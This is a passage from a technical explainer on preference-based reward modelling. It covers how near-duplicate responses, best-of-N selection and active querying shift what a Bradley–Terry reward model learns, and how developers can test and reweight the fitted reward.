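A copy shares its original's region of the space, so the two roughly split the original weight. If A, B and C each have a third of the space, adding a close copy of A leaves C with about a third, and B still ranks first. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, provided that annotators' rewards change smoothly across the space. (Their loss also includes a small penalty that keeps the rewards finite.)

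The guarantee is strongest for very close copies. In one of the paper's illustrations, three points in a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth point is added at a distance of 0.1 from the third, the two have a combined weight of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the third alone. A change of that size could still reverse the order of two nearly tied responses.

They also ran a case study with GPT-4o mini, which wrote descriptions of Paris and played the annotators who compared them. Each description focused on romance, art or food. The simulated annotators had these tastes:

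| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | romance | art | food |
| 30% | food | romance | art |
| 30% | art | food | romance |

Two datasets each had 1,000 comparisons between descriptions. The first used these three focuses, and the second added a fourth, "restaurants", which is nearly the same as food. A standard reward model gave romance the highest average reward when trained on the first dataset, but favoured art when trained on the second. With the weighted fit, the rewards for the original three focuses changed little between the datasets.

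The win rates predict the reversal. If annotators always followed these tastes, art would beat food 70% of the time and romance only 40% of the time. Art would overtake romance once food-related descriptions made up more than 40% of responses. Adding the fourth focus raises that share from 33% to 50%. Procaccia and colleagues caution that a plain request to describe Paris may not produce such distinct groups, and that the study doesn't show how common near-copies are in real datasets.

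There is some evidence that near-copies are common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave open-ended prompts to 25 language models and found that the 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about eight models on average. Sampling from several models may therefore not remove near-copies. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much of this similarity is real repetition. Among pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, 20–32% still had similarity scores above 0.8, the threshold *Artificial Hivemind* used for convergence.

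That criticism also applies to the weighted fit, which relies on embedding distances too. If the embedding places two different answers close together, the fit partly treats them as copies. Halpern and colleagues note that the weights also depend on the distance measure and on which region counts as the full response space. If C-like answers occupied a quarter of that region instead of a third, the weighted fit would rank A first.

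The weighted fit approximates the result the standard fit would give if annotators compared responses spread evenly over the whole space. A developer may not want this when repeated copies of a response reflect how often users will see it. Suppose a policy produces A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the weighted fit gives each a third of the weight. Training on the weighted fit with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 produces a policy that wins about 51% of comparisons with the original one, compared with 55% for the unweighted fit. The weights make sense when the number of copies is an accident of how someone assembled the dataset, but less sense when it reflects the policy's own behaviour.

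### Choosing a pair by score and then labelling it

Many developers generate several candidates and use a score to decide which ones to compare, rather than pairing responses at random. In *best-of-N* sampling, they draw N responses from a base distribution, usually the policy, and pick the best one according to an annotator, a reward model or an AI judge. They then pair it with either a random response from the same set or the worst one.

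As with edited responses, the selection changes only how often each pair appears, provided annotators then label the pair afresh. If the developer instead records the selected response as the winner, the selection also determines the labels.

To see the effect of selection alone, suppose an existing reward model scores A above B and B above C. The developer draws N responses from the policy that produces A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%, and sends the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to human annotators. With unlimited labels, the new reward model would learn the following.

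| N | A–B pairs | A–C pairs | B–C pairs | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 15% | 15% | 0.87, 0.60, 0 |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 5% | 0.40, 0.09, 0 |
| 8 | 43% | 56% | 0.7% | 0.22, −0.17, 0 |

At N = 8 the new model ranks C above B, although annotators pick B over C 80% of the time. A set of eight responses almost always contains A, so annotators hardly ever compare B with C. The model infers their order from comparisons with A, and C does slightly better against A than B does. The scorer that chose the pairs ranked the three responses in a sensible order, and the human labels were accurate.

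Under a correct Bradley–Terry model, this kind of selection couldn't change the limit, but it could still make each label more or less informative. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested this with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used an established reward model in place of annotators. It picked the higher-scoring response with probability equal to the sigmoid of the score gap, so the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model.

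They compared three ways of forming a pair:

- two random responses to the same prompt
- the two middle-ranked responses out of ten
- the highest- and lowest-ranked responses out of ten.

They trained reward models on the pairs and tested each one by using it to pick the best of 500 responses. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often brought little or no improvement. The random pairs had a similar average score gap to the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary sampling often produces pairs that are too similar to be of much use for training.

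A short calculation shows why. Suppose the reward has one feature with an unknown weight, and the true weight is 1. If two responses differ by Δ in that feature, the Fisher information from one label, which determines how precisely many labels can estimate the weight, is

Δ² · σ(Δ) · (1 − σ(Δ)).

For one feature, a moderately easy comparison gives the most information. The information is only 0.0025 at a gap of 0.1, where the label is nearly a coin flip. It peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time, and falls to 0.02 at a gap of 8 because nearly every label is the same. Sun and colleagues derive an error bound that gets worse when the true choice probability is close to 0 or 1, and conclude that the responses should be relatively close in reward.

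They addressed the problem of similar pairs by comparing responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models substantially when the responses to each prompt were similar, and made less difference when they were already diverse. The reward model that supplied the labels could easily compare a recipe with legal advice, but people may find such a comparison strange. Cross-prompt comparisons also connect responses that would otherwise be separate, so if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the ranking of two responses to one prompt could depend on which other prompts the developer included.

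### When the selection supplies the label

If the developer records the best of N as the winner without asking anyone to compare the two responses again, the reward model learns something different. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) derives exactly what it learns, assuming that one underlying reward determines which candidate is best and that no two responses tie.

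Start with a case that is easier to analyse than the usual practice. The chosen response is the best of N, and the rejected one is a separate, independent draw from the base distribution. Write F(y) for the probability that a random draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of N is y exactly when all N draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

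P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Because the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly, as with the strong and weak models discussed earlier. The fit converges to

r(y) = log(P_BoN(y)/P_base(y)) + constant.

This reward ranks responses in the same order as the underlying one. But the size of each gap depends on N and on the base distribution. When every individual response is rare, P_BoN(y)/P_base(y) is approximately N · F(y)^(N−1), so the gap between two responses y and y' is

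(N − 1) · ln(F(y)/F(y')).

For responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the fitted reward difference is (N − 1) · ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59(N − 1). Although the quality of each response stays the same, the fitted model gives the better one a 64% chance of winning at N = 2, 85% at N = 4, and above 99.9% at N = 16.

Pukdee and colleagues also analyse a version in which the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N draws. Its target is log(P_BoN/P_WoN), where P_WoN is the distribution of the worst of N. This target spaces responses quite differently from the previous one.

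| Percentiles compared | Rejected response is a random draw | Rejected response is the worst of N |
|---|---|---|
| 50th and 10th | 1.61(N − 1) | 2.20(N − 1) |
| 90th and 50th | 0.59(N − 1) | 2.20(N − 1) |
| 99th and 90th | 0.10(N − 1) | 2.40(N − 1) |

With a random rejected response, the reward mainly separates bad responses from average ones and hardly distinguishes good from excellent. Using the worst of N as the rejected response separates good from excellent much more.

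Since the gaps grow with N, increasing N has a similar effect to weakening the KL penalty. Suppose the base distribution is also the reference policy and the rejected response is a random draw. With a KL weight of 1, the best policy is the best-of-N distribution. With a KL weight of 0.1 and N = 4, it is the best-of-31 distribution. A developer who increases N without changing the KL weight may therefore get a policy much further from the reference policy than intended.

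The base distribution affects the gaps too. Suppose half of the candidates come from a weak model whose responses are all worse than the two being compared. The responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles move to the 95th and 75th, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.59(N − 1) to 0.24(N − 1). Their order can't change, unlike in the example with A, B and C, because there is a single underlying reward.

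The order can change if annotators disagree. Suppose a random annotator picks the best response from a set so large that it almost always contains A, B and C. With the four groups of annotators described earlier, 55% pick A, 40% pick B and 5% pick C. If the rejected response is an independent draw, the Bradley–Terry model again fits exactly, and each response's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between how often annotators pick it and how often it appears in the base distribution. When the policy produces A and B equally often, A ranks first. When it produces A 60% of the time and B 30% of the time, B ranks first. Producing A more often lowers its reward here, whereas with random pairs and fresh labels only C's frequency affected the order.

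### Best against worst has no finite target

Developers usually take the rejected response from the same set of N candidates, so the chosen response always scores higher than the rejected one. The recorded choice probability for any pair is therefore 0 or 1, which no finite reward gap can produce. If each response can be given any score, multiplying a correctly ordered reward by 10 always lowers the loss, so the loss can approach zero but never reaches a minimum.

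An independently drawn rejected response avoids this because it is sometimes better than the chosen one. The best of N responses is worse than a fresh draw with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 1/3 at N = 2 and 1/17 at N = 16. These reversed labels keep the gaps finite, even though they look like mistakes. The gaps grow with N because the reversals become rarer.

In practice, early stopping and the other limits mentioned earlier keep the scores finite, so these limits also determine the sizes of the reward gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the scores are bounded and the reward class is convex, the fit gets closer to the corresponding independent case as N increases. The difference is at most proportional to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is chosen at random, and it shrinks exponentially when the rejected response is the worst one.

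Automatic labels, like majority labels, don't show how divided annotators are. *West-of-N* (2024) nevertheless found that pairing the best and worst candidate responses can improve a reward model. It used an existing preference model to pick these responses through a tournament, then trained a new reward model on equal parts of the original data and the automatic pairs, so the mixture kept some of the disagreement among annotators. The gain was comparable to that from collecting more human feedback.

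Developers can also extend the strong-versus-weak pairing described earlier to more than two models. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark results, paired responses from different tiers, and recorded the one from the higher tier as chosen. This improved DPO for three of the four models trained, compared with the average two-model dataset, but the results stayed well below those from judge-labelled pairs. Mixing the tiers also breaks the independence condition, because a chosen response from the middle tier always comes with a rejected one from the lowest. The Bradley–Terry model therefore generally no longer fits the mixed data, even though it would fit each combination of tiers separately.

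### How large a set of candidates

Larger gaps make a ranking easier to learn, because it takes a bigger estimation error to reverse two responses. But a larger N narrows the range of comparisons. With an independent rejected response, both responses in a pair come from the worse half of the base distribution 12.5% of the time at N = 2. At N = 16 this happens about once in 131,000 pairs, so the data contain almost no direct evidence of which of two poor responses is worse. Connectivity, the measure introduced earlier of how well the training pairs constrain the test comparisons, therefore falls as N grows. When each pair consists of the best and worst of N samples, nearly all comparisons eventually involve the single best and single worst responses overall.

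Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lower bound on accuracy. The part of the bound due to estimation error is proportional to

1/(N² · λ),

where λ is the connectivity, and it also shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. A larger N helps through the first factor and hurts through the second. They conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small one when labels are plentiful.

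In the synthetic experiment, larger sets gave better accuracy when there were few comparisons. From 8,192 comparisons upwards, N = 2 matched or beat the larger sets, and at 131,072 its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8.

The experiment on real text only partly agreed with the earlier results. Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, used a Skywork reward model to select and label them, and trained a linear reward on frozen features. Larger sets again helped when there were few comparisons, and best-versus-worst pairs beat best-versus-random ones. With more data the differences mostly disappeared, but small sets never overtook large ones. They suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs don't cover all responses evenly.

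Best-of-N pairs also save less labelling than the pair counts suggest. In the UltraFeedback experiment, 2,048 best-of-16 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary pairs. But finding the best of N responses takes N − 1 pairwise comparisons. The paper's figure of about log₂ N is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. If people made every choice in pairs, the 2,048 sets would take 30,720 judgements, almost four times as many as the ordinary pairs. The advice to use large sets when labels are scarce therefore makes sense only if people can pick the best of a set at a glance, as they might with images, or if a model picks it.

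Developers can also change which candidates enter the set. The gap between two responses grows with the share of the base distribution that lies between them, so Pukdee and colleagues recommend adding candidates of intermediate quality between the responses that matter most. For a safety application, that would mean adding mediocre but harmless responses that fall between the harmful and the good ones.

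Pukdee and colleagues tested this by resampling candidates according to their scores, with N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy the most and adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially, which fits the recommendation well. On GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems, accuracy improved when they removed medium-scoring responses, and on UltraFeedback it improved when they removed medium- to high-scoring ones. They attribute both results to where the original responses' scores were already concentrated. That is plausible, but it means a developer needs to know the score distributions of both the candidates and the test responses to get a clear prediction from the rule.

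These experiments each used a single reward model or answer key to determine which response was better, so they don't test the reversals that disagreement among annotators can cause.

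## Letting an algorithm choose the pairs

In *active querying*, an algorithm uses earlier labels to choose the next pairs, whereas best-of-N selection keeps the same scorer throughout labelling. The aim is to collect fewer labels, because a human judgement costs much more than another sampled response.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) describe the usual loop in *Reviving The Classics*. A developer builds a large pool of unlabelled pairs, scores them with the current reward model, sends the highest-scoring batch to annotators, refits the reward model on all the labels so far, and repeats. Methods differ mainly in how they score a pair.

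### Rules for scoring a pair

The simplest rule selects the pairs whose predicted outcome is nearest 50%, because a label adds little information if the model could already predict it. The rule ranks pairs by the entropy of the predicted choice, which is 0.69 nats for a 50–50 prediction and 0.20 for a 95–5 one. But if a prediction is near 50% because people really are evenly split, another label adds little information too.

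To tell these cases apart, the developer can train an ensemble of reward models on the same data and select the pairs on which they disagree. One measure of disagreement, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If two models both predict 50%, the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. If one predicts 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so the score is 0.37.

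*Optimal design*, which comes from classical statistics, scores a whole batch at once. Assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features. For each pair, write p for the predicted choice probability and x for the difference between the two responses' features. The Fisher information in a batch is the matrix

I = Σ p(1 − p) · x xᵀ, with the sum running over the pairs.

For large samples, the inverse of I is the covariance of the estimated weights. *D-optimal* design picks the batch with the largest determinant of I, which gives the smallest region of plausible weights. As in the earlier one-feature calculation, a pair is informative when its responses differ a lot but the outcome is still in doubt. With several features, variety also increases the determinant, because two pairs whose responses differ in the same direction add less than two whose responses differ in different directions.

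Some developers instead select the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Each label then gives less information, but the labels cover responses that the model rates very highly or very poorly.

### How many labels selection saves

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models. For the D-optimal rule, they used the output of the reward network's last hidden layer as the features. In each round, they labelled between 125 and 1,000 of 20,000 candidate pairs. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts the information in earlier labels did best, both at ranking 500 responses to a prompt and at picking the top one. Their results also varied less between runs than those of the other methods. Using smaller batches and refitting more often improved the results further.

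Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, choose the prompt as well as the pair. Their algorithm, APO, measures how uncertain the reward gap of a pair is by

√(xᵀ H⁻¹ x),

where H is the Fisher information collected so far plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. It finds the most uncertain pair for each prompt, then queries the prompt whose pair is the most uncertain overall. If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the reward is linear in known features, the largest loss of reward on any prompt shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T after T labels.

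Choosing prompts at random has no such guarantee. Das and colleagues construct a case with N prompts in which one prompt depends on a feature that can't be learned from the others. A learner that queries T prompts at random will, with probability at least 1 − 2T/N, miss that prompt and get its answer wrong. For T = 1,000 labels and N = 100,000 prompts, this probability is at least 98%.

In an experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that APO selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy trained with the 10% of pairs that APO selected beat one trained with the random 40% in 60% of comparisons. APO also won by 60 to 40 on Anthropic's data. But Das and colleagues had built that training set so that more than half of its pairs had nearly equal scores, because they expected random selection to do badly on such a mix.

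Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the policy writes the responses instead of selecting from a pool. Half of their pairs are ordinary samples from the policy π. In the other half, one response comes from an optimistic variant of the policy, proportional to π(y)e^(r(y)), and the other from a pessimistic variant, proportional to π(y)e^(−r(y)), where r is DPO's implicit reward. The exact version of the scheme adjusts the half-and-half split for each prompt. Working through its formulas, the frequency of a pair for a given prompt is then proportional to

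π(y)π(y') / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))], where Δ = r(y) − r(y').

Pairs with a large predicted gap therefore come up more often than in plain sampling, whereas the near-50% rule makes them rarer. Sampling them more often cancels the flattening of the sigmoid at large gaps, so a DPO training step points approximately in the direction that most improves the true reward minus the KL penalty.

Feng and colleagues tested the scheme on Llama 3.1 8B with Anthropic's prompts. In iterative DPO, the scheme matched the final reward of the other sampling methods with about 40% less labelling and computing. It ended with a higher reward than plain sampling and a smaller KL divergence from the reference policy (25 versus 35).

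These savings are useful, but in all of these experiments a reward model or a sentiment classifier supplied the labels, so every choice was based on a single score for each response. Feng and colleagues generated the labels from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, and their statistical guarantee assumes that the model class contains the true reward.

Under those assumptions, selection affects only the noise, not the target. The corollary from Pukdee and colleagues applies to any pair distribution, including one an algorithm produces, provided that selection depends only on earlier labels, not on the current one. None of these experiments tested the case where no single score fits people's choices.

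### The three responses under any pair frequencies

An algorithm can produce any mix of the three pairs in the running example. Their shares of all comparisons are w_AB, w_AC and w_BC.

To find out which of A and B ranks first, start by giving them the same reward. The model then predicts 50% for A over B, and a single probability q for either of them over C. The best q is the average of the two true probabilities, weighted by frequency:

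q = (0.55·w_AC + 0.80·w_BC) / (w_AC + w_BC).

Now raise A's reward slightly. From the derivative of the logistic loss, the loss changes at the rate

w_AB·(0.50 − 0.60) + w_AC·(q − 0.55) = −0.10·w_AB + 0.25·w_AC·w_BC/(w_AC + w_BC).

If this is negative, raising A above B lowers the loss, and because the loss is convex, A also ends up above B at the minimum. So A outranks B exactly when

0.10·w_AB > 0.25·w_AC·w_BC/(w_AC + w_BC).

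In the inequality, 0.10 is A's margin over an even split in direct comparisons with B, and 0.25 is B's advantage over A in comparisons with C. The fraction that multiplies 0.25 is always smaller than either w_AC or w_BC, so B's advantage has little effect if either the A–C or the B–C pair is rare. When those two pairs are equally common, the inequality gives the earlier threshold of 5/13 for the A–B share.

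When an algorithm chooses the pairs, the Bradley–Terry model need not rank responses by average win rate, because that result requires the two responses in each pair to be drawn independently. Suppose the algorithm compares A with B 40% of the time, A with C 10% of the time, and B with C 50% of the time. If B wins 62% of its comparisons and A wins 59%, the fitted model still ranks A first. B's win rate is higher because 56% of its comparisons are against C, the weakest response, compared with 20% of A's.

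### Where each rule ends up

Suppose annotators first label all three pairs equally often, and an algorithm then selects pairs indefinitely, refitting a free score for each response as it goes. The selection rules settle on very different mixes:

| Rule | A–B | A–C | B–C | Rewards of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest 50% | almost all | few | few | 0.94, 0.54, 0 |
| D-optimal design | 36% | 32% | 32% | 0.71, 0.74, 0 |
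| Most uncertain reward gap (as in APO) | 30% | 34% | 35% | 0.69, 0.80, 0 |
| Largest predicted gap | few | few | almost all | 1.03, 1.39, 0 |

The near-50% rule puts A first, and the other rules put B first. After the equal start, the model predicts 48% for A over B, 67% for A over C and 68% for B over C, so the near-50% rule selects A–B. As labels accumulate, the prediction for A over B rises to 60%, its true value. The prediction for A over C rises to 72% and the prediction for B over C falls to 63%, so A–B is still nearest to 50%.

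A–C is actually the closest of the three pairs, at 55%, but the rule never selects it again because the model wrongly predicts that A wins by a wide margin.

The near-50% rule can also keep choosing A–C. If the first few labels happen to put that pair's prediction closest to 50%, and annotators then see the other two pairs rarely and equally often, the predictions settle at 55% for A over C, 42% for A over B and 62% for B over C. A–C therefore stays closest to 50%, and B ranks first. Chance differences in the first few labels can thus determine the final ranking, no matter how many labels follow.

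D-optimal design and APO spread their comparisons more evenly, giving about two-thirds of them to pairs with C, which is enough to put B first. An ensemble whose disagreement accurately reflects sampling noise would settle near the D-optimal mix, because one more label on a pair adds about the same information under either rule. Its disagreement also wouldn't reveal that the model is wrong, because every member is a Bradley–Terry model and, with enough data, they all converge to the same incorrect predictions.

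PILAF changes the mix of pairs much less. Suppose the policy produces A, B and C 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and its implicit rewards for them are 0.87, 0.60 and 0. The exact scheme lowers the A–B share of comparisons from 69% to 67% and raises the A–C share from 15% to 17%, and A still ranks first.

Whether a developer should prefer A or B depends on the intended use, but none of these rules for choosing pairs takes that use into account. The loss could also be much larger than in this example, since the loss from correlated pairs can be unlimited, as in the earlier chain of slightly more popular responses.

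### Worse than random selection

Bach's *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models* analysed this problem in 2006 for a family of models that includes logistic regression, and therefore the Bradley–Terry model with a linear reward.

Suppose that inputs normally come from a distribution p₀, but an algorithm samples them from another distribution, q. Bach proves that a misspecified model then converges to the best fit under q, as with the projected reward. Reweighting each label by p₀/q restores the best fit under p₀, but can add a lot of noise.

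Bach then compared three standard selection rules with random selection on simulated classification problems, using up to 100 labels. One rule chose the point with the most uncertain prediction, another chose the point that most reduced the variance of the estimate, and the third minimised the expected error under the current model. All three did worse than random selection and converged to the wrong estimate. Bach's formula predicted that adding an unweighted label at some points near the 50% boundary would make the model worse.

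The simulations used small, two-dimensional problems, and when the choice of points depends on earlier labels, Bach proves the results only for a correct model. Still, the simulations show that an active rule can do worse than random selection within the first 100 labels, not only in the limit of unlimited data.

### Biased judges and real votes

The model is wrong in a different way when an AI judge supplies the labels but the developer wants to know what people prefer. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show that selection can expose a judge's biases. For example, a judge might favour long answers in some comparisons and short ones in others, so that the errors cancel over a representative sample. If an algorithm selects mostly the first kind, the errors no longer cancel. This resembles win-matching, where the errors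 for each response cancel only under a particular pair distribution.

Nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD) fits the human reward and the judge's deviation from it together. It then selects comparisons that still carry information about the human reward after accounting for the judge's bias, with more weight on the parts of the reward that affect the policy most.

Du and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena votes with 17 AI judges. Each run started from the same model and added 256 to 1,024 judge labels and 32 to 512 human labels. Regret measures how far the resulting policy is from the one implied by a reward fitted to a separate set of human votes.

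| Selection of the judge's comparisons | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Accuracy on new human votes |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Nearest 50% | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.3% |

Labelling the near-50% pairs left the policy worse than collecting no new labels. D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection, although it did not predict new votes any better. The results don't show how much of the near-50% rule's failure came from exposed bias and how much from pairs that carried little information. Du and colleagues warn that NAOD can do worse than a simpler design if the model of the judge's deviation is poor.

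This test is harder than one with labels from a single reward model, because real people cast the votes. But it measures regret against a fitted reward with only two features. If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong about the voters, low regret means that a method has come close to a particular projection of their preferences.

### When fewer labels are worth a shifted target

The best defence of active querying is that developers always have a limited number of labels. Under that limit, a method that converges to a slightly wrong answer can be more accurate than one that converges slowly to the right answer.

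Suppose a developer wants to know A's lead over B in the projected reward for the current policy, which produces C 10% of the time. The lead is 0.26. Pairs sampled from the policy converge to it, with a variance of about 5.3/n after n comparisons of different responses. If all n comparisons are between A and B, the variance is only about 4.2/n, but the estimate converges to 0.41. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the lasting error of 0.14:

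policy pairs: 5.3/n

A–B pairs only: 4.2/n + 0.02

Comparing only A and B is more accurate than using the policy pairs up to about 55 labels. After 1,000 labels, its typical error is about twice as large (0.15 against 0.07). The break-even point depends on how wrong the model is. Halving the error that more labels can't remove would quadruple the break-even point.

After 50 labels, comparing only A and B puts A first 92% of the time, against 79% for pairs from the policy. This helps a developer whose target has A first. But if the developer wants the result of comparing all three pairs equally often, where B leads by 0.07, comparing only A and B puts the wrong response first 92% of the time, and more labels make this error more frequent.

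The Chatbot Arena results suggest that noise can be a larger problem than a shift in the model's target at realistic budgets. When Du and colleagues added only the human labels, at most 512 of them, regret rose to 18.25, about twice that of the starting model. The D-optimal rule changed the mix of comparisons, but any resulting shift in the target raised regret less than the reduction in noise lowered it. The rule's advantage might not last with much larger budgets.

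*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) gives some theoretical support for this defence, showing that the justification for an existing active learning method still holds when the model is slightly misspecified. To manage the trade-off, Bach's algorithm estimates both the error on the original distribution and the variance, then chooses weights between the fully corrected ones and the ones already in use. In the simulations, it beat random selection on average. Planning each new label with a weight of one worked better than planning it with the full correction, which suggests that removing all of the bias can add too much noise.

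### Separating the target from the selection

An algorithm can also choose the pairs without changing which Bradley–Terry scores are being estimated. Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, do this to decide which language model should answer each prompt. They estimate the choice probability m of every pair of models separately, and select pairs with probability proportional to m(1 − m), which favours close contests. They then fit the Bradley–Terry scores by solving the win-matching equations with pair weights fixed in advance.

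In the running example, this rule would eventually allocate 37% of comparisons to A–B, 38% to A–C and 25% to B–C. If the fixed weights are equal, the rewards still converge to 0.70, 0.77 and 0, as if annotators had seen the three pairs equally often. With weights of 9, 2 and 2, they converge to 0.87, 0.60 and 0, the result for the policy that rarely produces C. The developer has to choose which of these is the target, since the algorithm only determines where the estimates need more labels. The rule also can't get stuck on one pair by selecting close contests, because it estimates each m from labels on that pair and not from a Bradley–Terry prediction.

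Roy and colleagues tested the method in simulations, including one with three models whose choice probabilities no Bradley–Terry reward can match. Each run used 1,000 comparisons, the first 100 of them sampled uniformly. When they estimated each pair separately, their selection rule had substantially lower regret than uniform sampling in every scenario. This is the most direct evidence that active querying can reduce the number of labels needed under a wrong model without changing what is being estimated.

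The method is harder to apply to a reward model for text. Roy and colleagues assume a fixed, finite set of options and estimates of m that improve at a certain minimum rate. Developers can compare a handful of language models repeatedly on different prompts, but a response may appear in only one comparison. The developer would then have to estimate m with a preference model, which is least reliable for the kinds of pairs annotators rarely see.

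## Checking a fitted reward and reweighting its comparisons

After annotators have finished, a developer can still test whether the fitted reward depends on the mix of pairs and change how much each comparison counts. Some datasets allow neither, because their comparisons can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model.

### Comparisons that fit any preferences

Comparisons form a *tree* when they link all the responses without closing a loop. A tree over n responses has n − 1 pairs, and the model has n − 1 free reward gaps, so the model can match the choice probability of every pair in the tree exactly, whatever annotators prefer.

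Any two of the three pairs among A, B and C form a tree. The three possible trees give three different rankings, as the earlier table of missing pairs shows, so a good score on held-out comparisons is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry model is right. Reweighting the two pairs would not test the model either, because the fit already matches both pairs and would not change.

Only loops can contradict free scores. The number of independent contradictions that a dataset could contain is

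pairs compared − responses + separate groups of linked responses.

This number is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 for the full running example, and 4,851 for a hundred responses with every pair compared. For a typical reward-model dataset, where N responses appear in N/2 separate comparisons, it is N/2 − N + N/2 = 0. Such a dataset can still conflict with a reward model that computes scores from text, because the model has to give similar texts similar scores. The developer then needs the small, fully compared set of responses described earlier to tell whether the Bradley–Terry model or the network caused the conflict.

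### Refitting with different weights

If the Bradley–Terry model is right and the network can express the reward, reweighting the pairs changes the fitted reward gaps only through sampling error. A developer can therefore test these assumptions by giving one type of pair more weight, refitting, and checking whether the gaps change by more than sampling error.

Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs. On average, the fit puts B ahead of A by 0.07, while counting every A–B comparison twice puts A ahead by 0.12. Each lead has a standard error of about 0.09, so neither is convincing alone. But the change of 0.19 has a standard error of only about 0.025, because both fits use the same answers and most of the noise cancels. The developer can therefore be confident that the weights matter well before knowing which response leads under either set.

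To estimate that standard error, the developer can resample the comparisons with replacement many times and refit both ways on each resample. If the reward model is a neural network, the developer also needs several training runs per weighting to measure how much the results vary by chance, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. Freezing the network and refitting only its last layer takes less compute and removes most of this variation, but it tests a more restricted reward.

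The most useful weights to try imitate a different reasonable choice of pairs, such as one with more responses from the current policy or fewer from a weak model. If a reward gap barely changes under all of these weights, the developer can rely on it even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If it changes a lot, the cause may be disagreement among annotators or a network that is too small, and this check doesn't show which.

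### Comparing predictions with choices

Another check is to compare predicted choice rates with observed ones, but a standard calibration chart can hide the problem completely because it groups comparisons by predicted probability. When all three pairs in the example are equally common, the model predicts 67% for A over C and 68% for B over C, so both pairs fall in the same group. Annotators actually choose A over C in 55% of comparisons and B over C in 80%. The predicted and observed rates both average 67.5%, so the chart looks perfect for that group, although the model is wrong by almost 12 percentage points on each pair.

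Win-matching guarantees this agreement because the fit has to reproduce C's total wins. For the same reason, checking overall win rates by response, or by the model that wrote the responses, will usually show no discrepancy.

The groups need to depend on both responses in a pair. For example, a developer could separate pairs with two responses from the current policy, pairs with one from the current policy and one from an older version, and pairs from two other models. Within each group, the developer should use a rule that ignores the labels to decide which response counts as the first, such as putting the longer one first. In the running example, separating out the A–B pairs would show a predicted rate of 48% and an observed rate of 60%. With 333 labels on that pair, the standard error of the observed rate is 2.7 points, so the gap is easy to detect.

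### Testing triangles

The most direct test is to collect all three comparisons among three responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here they miss by

0.405 + 1.386 − 0.201 = 1.59.

With m labels on each pair, the standard error of this sum is about 3.8/√m. A test at the 5% level with 50 labels per pair, or 150 in total, would reject the model about five times in six. Smaller violations require far more labels. In the earlier, harmless case where annotators pick A over C 84% of the time, the sum is off by only 0.13, and detecting that equally often would take almost 9,000 labels per pair.

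Developers who can't afford repeated labels can collect many triangles with one label per side, each from a different annotator. In the example, the labels have a 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.45, or 22%, chance of forming the cycle "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A", and a 4% chance of forming the opposite cycle. Any Bradley–Terry reward makes the two cycles equally likely, so developers can pool triangles from prompts with different rewards. Sixty triangles like this one would produce about 13 cycles in one direction and 3 in the other.

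Pooling triangles across prompts only works if the direction of a cycle means the same thing on every prompt. One way to ensure this is to take the three responses in every triangle from the same three models, in a fixed order. Violations that run in opposite directions on different prompts would still cancel out, so a balanced count of cycles doesn't prove that the Bradley–Terry model is right.

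### Moving the projection

If a check shows that the reward depends on the pairs, the developer can choose the pair distribution that should count and reweight the existing comparisons to imitate it. Let w(y, y') be the pair distribution in the data, t(y, y') the one the developer wants, and ℓ(y, y') the expected loss on a pair. Then

Σ t(y, y') · ℓ(y, y') = Σ w(y, y') · [t(y, y')/w(y, y')] · ℓ(y, y').

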